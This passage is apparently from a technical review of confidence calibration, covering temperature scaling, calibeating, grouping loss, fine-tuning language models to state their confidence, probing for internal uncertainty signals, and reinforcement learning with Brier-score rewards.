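probability of category k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

The network's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, which lowers the confidence. Guo and colleagues kept the network fixed and chose the T with the lowest log loss on the held-out images. Dividing the logits by T doesn't change which one is largest, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same.

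With two categories, a temperature of 2 halves the log-odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A confidence of 98% means odds of 49 to 1, which become 7 to 1, or 87.5%. A confidence of 80% becomes 67%, and 50% does not change.

The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for some of the networks tested. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the observed frequency for its bin. Matrix scaling computes each corrected logit from all the original logits.

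| Network and data | Uncorrected | Temperature | Histogram binning | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (110 layers), CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 2.66% | 25.49% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% | 6.48% | 13.24% |
| ResNet (152 layers), ImageNet photographs | 5.48% | 1.86% | 4.36% | Did not converge |
| Text network, 20 News articles | 8.02% | 4.11% | 3.60% | 9.10% |
| Text network, Reuters articles | 0.85% | 0.91% | 1.75% | 1.58% |

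On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling overfits because it fits 10,100 parameters on only 5,000 held-out images. Another method fits a separate multiplier for each category, but the multipliers came out nearly equal, which implies that the ResNet's miscalibration was almost entirely due to the overall scale of its logits.

Temperature scaling does little for a network that is already well calibrated, as the Reuters result shows, and may make its calibration worse. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) reports that temperature scaling raised the ECE of one network, trained on the Brier score, from 0.92% to 1.88%.

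### Why the ranking stays the same

AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks right answers against wrong ones. Suppose a right answer has confidence a, a wrong one has confidence b, and g is a strictly increasing correction. Then g(a) is greater than g(b) exactly when a is greater than b, and ties remain ties, so AUROC is unchanged. Resolution is unchanged too, because two answers share a confidence after the correction exactly when they shared one before.

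The correction can therefore improve only the reliability term of the Brier score. If 87.5% of the answers given 98% confidence are right, lowering their confidence to 87.5% reduces their average Brier score by 0.105², or about 0.011. A correction that merges neighboring confidence values, as binning does, may also lose some resolution.

Temperature scaling can change how predictions rank by confidence when there are more than two categories, because it acts on all the logits, not just the final confidence. Suppose a network gives one image a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog. For another image, it gives "truck" a 70% chance and each of 30 other categories a 1% chance. At T = 2, each new probability is proportional to the square root of the old one. Confidence falls to 55% for the cat and 22% for the truck, so the order of the two images reverses and AUROC can change.

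### Setting the temperature before a language model answers

A language model applies the temperature each time it picks a token (a word or part of a word), so the effects build up over an answer. This build-up let Lamb and colleagues improve both discrimination and calibration with one fitted temperature. They tested three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, and fitted the temperature on about 60,000 questions from each dataset. They then sampled ten answers to each test question, grouped them by meaning, and treated the model as less certain the more widely its answers spread across meanings.

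The table shows how well this spread separated right from wrong answers for one of the models, Qwen, measured by AUROC. The two fixed temperatures come from earlier research.

| Questions | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| Natural Questions | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| SQuAD | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |

For this comparison, Lamb and colleagues graded a separate answer made by taking the most likely token at each step. Temperature doesn't affect that answer, so the gain must come from a better measure of uncertainty. On the first two datasets, most of the gain came from simply lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5. With some other ways of weighting the samples, 0.5 did slightly better than the fitted value on Natural Questions.

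More flexible corrections, including one that set a different temperature for each token, generally did worse than the single fitted temperature. Lamb and colleagues suggest that these corrections overfit to filler words. Changing the sampling temperature can reduce the reporting loss, because it changes how much of the model's internal signal shows up in its samples.

### Correcting forecasts as outcomes arrive

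Temperature scaling needs a set of known outcomes before it can start. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes a correction that updates as outcomes arrive. Whenever the forecaster gives a probability, the procedure looks up the earlier occasions with the same forecast and reports how often the event happened. If it rained on 40% of the earlier days given a 70% chance of rain, the next 70% forecast becomes 40%.

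In the long run, this lowers the forecaster's Brier score by at least its reliability term. The name "calibeating" means beating a forecaster by the amount of its calibration error. After t yes-or-no forecasts that use N different numbers, the corrected score exceeds the original score minus reliability by at most

(N / t) × (ln(t / N) + 1).

If the final frequency for each number were known in advance, substituting it for the number would remove the reliability term exactly. The running shares are less accurate, but the extra penalty from the nth use of a number is at most 1/n. The total extra penalty after n uses is therefore at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows only as fast as the logarithm of n.

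The guarantee holds for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent to defeat the procedure, but it takes a lot of data to become useful. For a forecaster who uses eleven different numbers, the bound is 0.21 after 200 forecasts and 0.009 after 10,000, while the reliability terms in the experiments with people were mostly below 0.1. These bounds describe the worst case, and the usual value should be smaller. The forecaster must also repeat the same numbers, because the procedure has no past outcomes to use for a number that has never appeared before.

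Foster and Hart show that no procedure can guarantee a score below the original score minus reliability. To do better, a procedure needs information that the forecasts don't contain, such as a second forecaster's predictions. It can then look up earlier occasions with the same pair of forecasts, and in the long run it does at least as well as correcting either forecaster alone. The pair may also discriminate better than either one, but two forecasters who each use eleven possible values can produce 121 different pairs, so learning takes longer.

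A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes in the right way can become calibrated whatever the outcomes are. Foster and Hart therefore recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, which also rewards distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

Foster and Hart's calibeating results were at first mainly about the Brier score. In *Proper Calibeating* (2026), they ask whether the results hold for other proper scores. Calibration carries over to every bounded proper score, because that score's reliability term approaches zero whenever the Brier score's does, but calibeating does not always carry over. In one example, the first of two perfectly calibrated forecasters calibeats the second on the Brier score but not on another proper score, so which of two calibrated forecasters is more informative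 can depend on the score used.

The simple running-share procedure still works for every proper score whose penalties change smoothly with the forecast. Many practical decisions produce scores with jumps. If a doctor treats every patient whose forecast risk is above 50%, the penalty jumps when the forecast crosses 50%. For bounded scores with such jumps, Foster and Hart offer a more complicated procedure that randomizes its forecasts. The logarithmic score is unbounded and must be handled separately, because a running share of zero would bring an infinite penalty if the event then happened.

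### When training leaves nothing to correct

Some networks come out of training already calibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an exact condition for this. For a model with output f, they ask how much a smooth correction κ could lower the Brier score:

gap = E(f − Y)² − min over κ of E(κ(f) − Y)².

A correction is smooth here if the adjustment it makes, κ(f) − f, changes no faster than f does. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, which is the largest value of E[(Y − f)η(f)] over all functions η that stay between −1 and 1 and change no faster than f. It is zero only when the model is perfectly calibrated. The two quantities constrain each other:

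(smooth calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error).

Adding η(f) to the model's output lowers the Brier score by 2E[(Y − f)η(f)] − E[η(f)²]. The first term is at most twice the smooth calibration error and the second only reduces the gain, which gives the upper bound. The lower bound uses the smaller adjustment βη(f), where β = E[(Y − f)η(f)]. This adjustment lowers the score by at least 2β² − β² = β². So if a model is miscalibrated, some smooth correction would lower its loss.

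If the network can represent such corrections, for example with an extra layer, training will tend to find them, so a well-trained network should end up close to calibrated. But the condition compares the model only with corrected versions of itself, so a model can meet it without discriminating between cases. Model B, which always gives 70%, satisfies it perfectly because any other constant would score worse.

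The bounds also allow a model with a small gap to be noticeably miscalibrated. A model whose Brier score could improve by 0.0001 may have a smooth calibration error of 0.01, and one whose score could improve by 0.01 may have an error of 0.1.

Some models can't represent the correction they need. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve relating a measurement to the probability of a positive. Half of the cases are negative, with measurements spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with measurements spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of a positive is therefore 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. The best-fitting curve gives about 79% at a measurement of 0.9, where the true probability is 50%, and 83% at 1.1, where it is 100%. The model minimizes a proper loss as far as an S-curve can, but its outputs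 still map to the wrong probabilities, which a table of corrected values would fix.

The condition concerns the loss on new cases, which helps explain why the overconfident networks of 2017 were miscalibrated. They were trained to minimize the loss on small training sets, where it was a poor guide to the loss on new images. Błasiok and colleagues suggest, as an informal explanation and not a theorem, that later networks are better calibrated because they train on so much data that the two losses are nearly equal.

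Penalizing large weights during training can also improve calibration. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) proves a calibration guarantee for this method. The result fits Guo and colleagues' finding that strengthening such a penalty kept improving calibration well after accuracy had stopped improving.

### Cases that share a score

No correction of a classifier's scores can remove the grouping loss, which Meelis Kull and Peter Flach named in 2015. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives every patient in a group a 60% risk of cancer, but everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do. The average Brier score for the group is 0.24, but it would be 0.08 if the classifier gave each half its actual risk.

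Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated this loss in existing networks by using a decision tree to divide the cases in each score bin into groups, based on the activity in the network's second-to-last layer. They built the tree on half of the data and measured the share of correct answers in each group on the other half.

Two errors would inflate the estimate. First, measured accuracy differs between small regions by chance. With 30 images per region and a true accuracy of 70%, chance alone produces a variance of 0.007 between regions. Second, the scores within a bin differ slightly, and these differences account for some of the variation in accuracy. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtracted both effects. In simulations with a known grouping loss, the corrected estimate was slightly below the true value, while the uncorrected one was much too high.

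They applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. They found little or no grouping loss on new photographs of the same kind, but most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same objects. For ConvNeXt, one of the more accurate networks, this loss was larger than the loss from miscalibration. Correcting ConvNeXt's scores made it calibrated overall, but it remained strongly overconfident on some groups of images and underconfident on others. The groups seemed to reflect how realistic an image was and what type of rendition it showed.

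A language model trained to recognize five topics in questions showed the same pattern. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found no evidence of grouping loss on those topics but did find it on five new ones, both before and after recalibration.

The tree used the network's internal activity, so the differences it found were present inside the network but missing from the score. In the finer accounting, this is a reporting loss. A correction that uses more than the score could recover some of the missing information. *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which half of all patients develop sepsis, but 80% of women and 20% of men do. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Correcting the forecast separately for each sex lowers the Brier score to 0.16. This correction adds discrimination without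 changing the original predictor. A separate classifier trained to judge a language model's answers can also add discrimination.

### When the data change

Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out images come from the same distribution as later ones. *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021) points out that temperature scaling has no mechanism for handling a shift in that distribution. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* tested calibration under such a shift, using photographs increasingly corrupted by, for example, motion blur. Calibration error generally grew with the corruption, whether the network used no correction, a single temperature or a separate temperature for each image. Separate temperatures consistently gave the lowest error, probably because they could respond to signs of corruption in the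 image.

A change in the mix of cases can also make a correction inaccurate, just as it made model B miscalibrated. In the cancer example, if the high-risk subgroup shrinks to a quarter of the patients given a 60% chance of cancer, only 40% of all the patients given that chance have cancer.

New outcomes can repair the average again, although calibeating may do so slowly. Suppose that forecasts of 70% come true 70% of the time in the first 1,000 cases and 40% in the next 1,000. The running share that came true is then 55%, which is 15 points too high for current cases. Foster and Hart's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it compares the procedure with the best single replacement for each number over the whole period, which here is also 55%. Using only recent outcomes would adapt faster, but the estimate would be noisier because it would rest on fewer cases.

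## Fine-tuning language models to state their confidence

Recalibration can't recover information that a score leaves out, which is why a calibrated classifier can still have a large grouping loss. A language model's stated confidence is text, like its answers, so engineers can train the model to write something more informative. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of new examples. How much fine-tuning can achieve depends on whether the model has information about its own errors that its stated confidence leaves out.

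### What untrained reports leave out

Ghosh and colleagues compared three confidence signals on the same factual questions and mathematics problems, using five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The first signal was stated confidence, for which the models chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". The second was internal and came from a probe that read the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The third was how well ten sampled answers to each question agreed. All three signals were available for 842 test questions, and the models got 28% of these right.

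| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
| Hypothetical constant 28% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |

Stated confidence had the best expected calibration error (ECE) of the three signals but the worst Brier score. Its ECE was low because it stayed near the base rate, and it never exceeded 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set.

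Those probabilities came from Ghosh and colleagues rather than the models. They gave each label a fixed probability and then recalibrated the signals separately for each combination of model and question set, so a low ECE was to be expected. The separate corrections also added some resolution. Reporting 15% on every question in a hard set and 45% on every question in an easier one helps predict which answers are right, even though the reports don't vary within each set. Mostly for this reason, the correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.09 to 0.83 after the corrections. All three signals gained resolution this way, so within a single question set, agreement was probably more than twice as informative as stated confidence.

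The wording of the request also had a large effect. When the models had to state confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, 87% of their responses were 90 or higher. A third format offered one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for passing. A model with probability p of being right can expect 3p − 2 points from answering, so it should pass only if p is below two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated confidence of 90 or more. The rank correlations between the three formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, all below the 0.60 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for treating the formats as measures of the same thing.

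Verbal hedges have similar problems. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence by how rarely the model's other sampled responses contradicted that sentence, then averaged this over all the sentences with a given hedge, such as "I think". Confidence in individual sentences covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, but the averages for different hedges were close together. The averages also shifted between datasets. For GPT-5, averages from one dataset were off by 0.11 on new questions from that dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. Qwen3-32B ranked its hedges consistently across datasets (a correlation of 0.88), but the correlation fell to 0.27 without the unhedged sentences, so most of the consistency came from whether the model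 hedged rather than which hedge it used.

Larger models are also poor at stating their confidence. In *Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment Across Languages and Local Settings*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely their finished answers were to be right. On trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Claude. On logic puzzles, the AUROC was about 0.69 for both, and the ECE was 0.29 for GPT-5.4 and 0.47 for Claude. In their review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) report that studies consistently find that the probabilities a model assigns to its answer tokens separate right from wrong answers better than its stated confidence does.

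### Teaching a model to report its own agreement

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that training helps. They argued that prompting alone does not produce good calibration, and showed that fine-tuning on a thousand graded answers was enough to beat the standard methods. The training worked well only when it changed the model's internal features.

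Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used graded answers less directly. For each training question, they sampled ten answers from the model and took the share that matched the most common answer as a consistency score. They then graded the most common answers and calculated how often those answers were right at each level of consistency. In their example, when eight of the ten samples agree, the most common answer might be right only 35% of the time. The target confidence for every question with that level of consistency would then be 35%, plus or minus up to five percentage points of random noise.

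The researchers trained the model on sentences that gave its own most common answer and the target confidence. They left wrong answers uncorrected, so the examples taught the model few new facts. Adding noise to the target confidence kept the model from repeating a handful of round numbers. GPT-4.1-mini used 81 different confidence values on trivia questions with the noise and 12 without it, but neither calibration nor discrimination changed measurably.

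Steyvers and colleagues used three question sets: MMLU-Pro (college-level multiple choice, usually with ten options), GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems) and TriviaQA. They removed many of the questions to which the model gave the same answer all ten times, because these were common, and this left a harder mix than the original sets. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini before and after training on each set, tested on new questions from the same set. The last column gives the AUROC of the consistency score itself.

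| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AUROC of consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 30% → 33% | 0.61 → 0.05 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.71 |
| GSM8K | 21% → 21% | 0.75 → 0.04 | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA | 49% → 50% | 0.41 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.79 |

Always stating 21% confidence would have reduced the ECE on GSM8K to zero, but AUROC also rose to 0.76, which shows that the trained model's stated confidence helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

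Fine-tuning could improve discrimination without adding knowledge because the model's behavior already contained information about which answers were likely to be correct. Before training, the model mostly reported confidence values such as 85%, 90% and 95%, although its sampled answers agreed on some questions and varied on others. On GSM8K, the level of agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.80, while the reported confidence was barely better than chance. The reports left out much of the information in the samples, and fine-tuning removed much of this reporting loss. The trained model can also state its confidence in a single pass, without sampling ten answers.

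The trained reports nearly matched the consistency score on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, and did slightly better than it on TriviaQA. One possible reason is that ten samples give a noisy score. If a model would give its most common answer 80% of the time in the long run, the share among ten samples typically varies by about 13 points. Training on many noisy targets lets a model learn the average for similar questions, which can be more accurate than the target for any one question. The comparison is rough, though, because the consistency score predicts whether the most common answer is right, while the report is about a single answer.

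Steyvers and colleagues also used an information measure to calculate how much a model's stated confidence reduced uncertainty about which of its answers were right. After training, GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence removed only 8% of that uncertainty on MMLU-Pro, 16% on GSM8K and 27% on TriviaQA.

### What the graded answers contributed

Steyvers and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-4.1-mini on the raw consistency scores. These versions learned to report 80% confidence when eight answers out of ten agreed, regardless of how often such answers were right.

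| Questions | ECE, raw scores | ECE, graded targets | AUROC, raw scores | AUROC, graded targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The graded answers greatly improved calibration but left discrimination, which had come from sampling alone, almost unchanged. Outcome feedback in this method repaired only the mapping fault, as calibration graphs did for Stone and Opel's students.

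This follows from how Steyvers and colleagues used the outcomes. They averaged the outcomes at each level of consistency to set the training targets, which in effect recalibrated the consistency scores. Recalibration keeps the scores in the same order as long as accuracy rises with consistency, and averaging discards information about individual questions. Kapoor and colleagues kept that information by training on individual right and wrong answers. A model trained this way could learn that it tends to be wrong about, say, dates, even when all ten of its answers agree. Outcomes can therefore improve discrimination in principle, but not through the training targets that Steyvers and colleagues used.

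Another fine-tuning method, ESMA, improved discrimination. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) compares whether a model can answer a question with whether it reports that it can. Among the commercial models, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest raw match between the two, at 90.7%. But a model that answers 90% of questions correctly and always reports that it knows the answer would match 90% of the time. The paper also uses d′, which measures how well the reports separate right answers from wrong ones, with zero meaning no separation. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest d′ of the commercial models, 0.68. After ESMA training, a Qwen model with three billion parameters reached 1.02, the highest of any model tested, although its answers were much less accurate.

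### New subjects and a different task

Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to new subjects. They trained GPT-4.1-mini on all three question sets together, then tested it on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MetaMedQA (medical cases) and LegalBench (legal reasoning). They trained some versions on a different task, choosing which of two questions the model was more likely to answer correctly. The table shows the quality of stated confidence after each kind of training.

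| | Untrained | Trained to state confidence | Trained to compare questions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: ECE | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| TruthfulQA: AUROC | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA: ECE | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| MetaMedQA: AUROC | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| LegalBench: ECE | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| LegalBench: AUROC | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

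Training models to state their confidence raised AUROC by an average of 0.17 on familiar subjects but only 0.05 on new ones. It reduced ECE by an average of 0.57 on familiar subjects but only 0.03 on new ones.

On TruthfulQA, discrimination improved but calibration got worse. The other model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, had almost the same rise in ECE, from 0.08 to 0.18. A likely reason is that TruthfulQA was easier than the training questions. GPT-4.1-mini got about two thirds of its training questions wrong but about 80% of TruthfulQA right. Reporting 35% confidence may be sensible for a question with ten options, but TruthfulQA questions have only two, so a guess is right half the time. The trained model would then be underconfident, like people who learn their confidence scale on hard questions and move to easy ones. However, ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, and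 a model that consistently repeats a popular misconception could also be overconfident.

Training on a single subject gave more erratic results. After training on GSM8K alone, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.41 to 0.10, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.75 to 0.71. The model apparently became less confident in general, which improves calibration on any set of questions where it was badly overconfident. Training on TriviaQA alone cut the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 21% to 6%.

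Learning to compare questions didn't improve stated confidence, and learning to state confidence didn't improve comparisons. Comparison training involved no numbers, so there was no reason to expect it to fix calibration, but it could have improved discrimination if both tasks depended on the same signal. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines. Training can therefore remove the reporting loss from one kind of report and leave it in another.

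Training on both tasks gave the best discrimination on all three new subjects. Llama's stated confidence also improved on average, but its comparisons were worse than after comparison training alone. The combined training used more examples, which may account for part of the benefit.

### Was the signal already there?

Agreement among sampled answers shows that a model's behavior contains information about its errors. It doesn't show that the model has this information available while it is writing a confidence report. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, presented at ICML 2026, tests the idea that models already have a weak signal of this kind and that training connects it to their reports. If this is right, four things should be true of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters:

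- Its stated confidence should follow its uncertainty even before training on confidence.
- Training on one kind of self-assessment should improve another.
- After training, its uncertainty should be easier to read from its activations while it reports confidence.
- Changing those activations should change the reports.

To measure uncertainty separately, the researchers had the model answer each multiple-choice question directly and recorded how it spread its probability over the options. The model's stated confidence matched this uncertainty better than chance before any training on confidence, and the match improved with training. The researchers also trained the model on a second task, in which it could either answer a question or delegate it. This training used only the labels "answer" and "delegate", yet it also improved the match between numerical confidence and uncertainty. After training,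 a linear probe could recover more of the uncertainty from the model's activations. Changing the activations along directions related to confidence shifted the model's stated confidence but left its accuracy largely the same, so the intervention did not simply damage the model's knowledge.

This is good evidence that training exposes an existing signal, but that signal is the model's uncertainty among its options, and a model can be certain and wrong. Matching reports more closely to this uncertainty reduces the reporting loss only to the extent that the uncertainty predicts errors.

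A related study of a larger model, *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B*, found directions in the model's activations that track uncertainty on multiple-choice questions. The same directions carried over to other datasets, to stated confidence and to delegation. Pushing the activations along them changed how often the model delegated. Removing them had weaker and less consistent effects, which suggests that the model has other ways of deciding whether to delegate.

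*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced one such route in Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The researchers gave the model a trivia question, its own earlier answer, a line break, and then a request for a confidence rating. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows. If the model computed its confidence only after the request, changing those activations should have had little effect on the rating.

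The researchers first calculated the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence answers and added it at one position at a time. Adding it at the line break moved the rating up or down, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Adding it at the last position before the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35, and adding it at the token just after the line break had no effect. Next, they replaced the activations at the line break with those from another question. The rating moved toward the other question's confidence, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect.

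The researchers also blocked the flow of information between positions. With a short prompt, blocking information from the line break to the final position changed about 21% of the ratings. Blocking information from the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking an unrelated token did. Together, these results suggest that the model forms a confidence signal as it finishes the answer and retrieves it when asked for a rating.

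The model's stated confidence reflects more than the probability of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. But the ratings still left out useful information, since the average token probability predicted correctness better than they did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71.

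The timing of the signal may help explain why training on one of Steyvers and colleagues' two tasks did not improve performance on the other. In one task, the model stated its confidence after giving an answer. In the comparison task, it had to choose between two questions before answering either one, so it could not have used a signal that forms only once an answer is complete. This explanation is untested, and the two research groups used different models.

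### Surface features of the question

Stated confidence may depend more on the question's wording than on the answer. A question about an obscure village looks harder than one about Paris, even to a reader who hasn't tried to answer either. *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* raises the related worry that a model may have learned from human writing how much confidence people usually express in a given context, and may report that without using any signal about its own answer.

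Ghosh and colleagues found evidence for the first worry. They trained probes to predict whether a model's ten answers would disagree more than usual. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier based only on which words appeared in the prompt, giving rarer words more weight. On factual questions, the probes often became informative within the first 5% of the network's layers, but in nine of eleven cases they did no better at that depth than the word-based classifier.

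The results differ deeper in the network and on arithmetic. Averaged over the factual cases, the word-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.81, and the probe at its best layer had 0.88. On GSM8K, the averages were 0.55 and 0.71. Picking the best of 21 layers inflates the probes' scores, but the words of an arithmetic problem were clearly a poor guide to whether the model's answers would agree. The probes also predicted whether answers would disagree, not whether they were wrong, and they used the model's state before it had answered, so they could not detect a signal that forms later.

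Kapoor and colleagues' results raise similar doubts, because many of their models could estimate the uncertainty of other models in addition to their own. A model has no access to another model's activations, so it must rely on the question, the answer and its own knowledge of the subject. Fine-tuning may therefore partly teach models to recognize which questions are difficult in general.

Kumaran and colleagues offer their swap experiment as evidence that the line break carries confidence and not merely the content of the question. The result is evidence against the line break storing only the question's specific content, because the effect depended on the model's confidence on the other question. But it doesn't show how the model arrived at that confidence, since a summary such as "this looks like a hard question" would transfer between prompts just as well. Two other results are better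 evidence on this point. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20% of the ratings, and steering the model just before it began to answer had no effect, so the confidence signal depends at least partly on the answer.

Kale's experiment provides a behavioral check because the models also reported their confidence before attempting each problem. The question was worded the same way both times.

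| | AUROC before answering | AUROC after answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Only Claude's mathematics result shows a large gain from stating confidence after answering rather than before. The other differences are small compared with their margins of error, and on logic puzzles Claude's confidence was, if anything, more informative before it answered. In most of these cases, the confidence the models stated after answering may have reflected little beyond what they could already tell from the question.

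*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes the Delegate Game, which is meant to avoid relying on self-reports. A model first learns how often a teammate is right, then decides which questions to answer and which to hand over. If it can tell which questions it would get wrong, it can score higher than by answering everything. Several leading models did so, but less often on short factual questions than on reasoning questions. Delegation does not prove that a model has an internal signal, since it could hand over whatever looks difficult.

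A model can reasonably use surface features, since they are part of the evidence and a forecaster who ignores them has an extraction loss. But if a model has learned that long questions are hard and is then tested on a subject where short ones are harder, its confidence will be wrong even though its scale was right for the training questions. A signal tied to the answer should transfer better. The smaller gains on medicine and law are consistent with a model using both kinds of signal, but they could also appear if the model relied only on an internal signal that was less reliable on unfamiliar subjects.

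## Reinforcement learning with a scoring-rule reward on question answering

Steyvers and colleagues averaged outcomes into target confidences before training, which discarded much of their information about individual questions. Reinforcement learning uses each outcome directly. The model writes several responses to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. What the model learns about confidence depends on whether the reward takes confidence into account.

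### A reward that ignores confidence

The usual reward for training models to reason is correctness-only, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p whether the model states 10% confidence or 100%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward's miscalibration penalty as the expected reward a model loses by stating a confidence other than p. For a correctness-only reward, this penalty is always zero. In the paper's comparison of several rewards, correctness-only training generally left models the most overconfident.

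The missing penalty explains why confidence need not improve, but not why it ends up so high. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model this way on a set of factual questions. Their figures imply that before training it stated about 93% confidence on average and was right 40% of the time. Afterwards it stated almost 100% and was right 63% of the time. They had not asked for confidence during training, so the rise was a side effect of training on answers. (Some update rules also push confidence upward themselves.)

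Expected calibration error (ECE) on these questions fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model answered more of them correctly. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

Correctness-only training may also weaken one of the signals behind a good confidence report, the agreement among a model's sampled answers. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) report in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* that this training often concentrates a model's answers to a question on one answer. Agreement should then be a weaker sign of which answers are wrong.

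### Adding a Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), asks the model for an answer and a confidence q. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 50% confidence, they earn 0.75 and −0.25. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as for any forecast, so the expected reward is

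p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²
= p² − (q − p)².

The best confidence for any given answer is therefore q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right can earn 0.36 on average, while one with a 30% chance can earn an average of at most 0.09. Without the correctness term, the Brier penalty alone would give a perfect score to a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

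The theorem guarantees calibration at the optimum but not discrimination. If the model cannot tell the questions apart, the best confidence to report is the base rate every time.

Averaged over many questions, the reward equals accuracy minus the Brier score. A model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence earns 0.63 − 0.37 = 0.26. Always stating 63% instead raises this to 0.40. To earn more, the model has to answer more questions correctly or state higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones.

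### Questions with missing evidence

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which the model has to find among irrelevant ones. The researchers kept both useful paragraphs for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest. The model reasoned, gave an answer, analyzed what might be wrong with it, and then stated its confidence.

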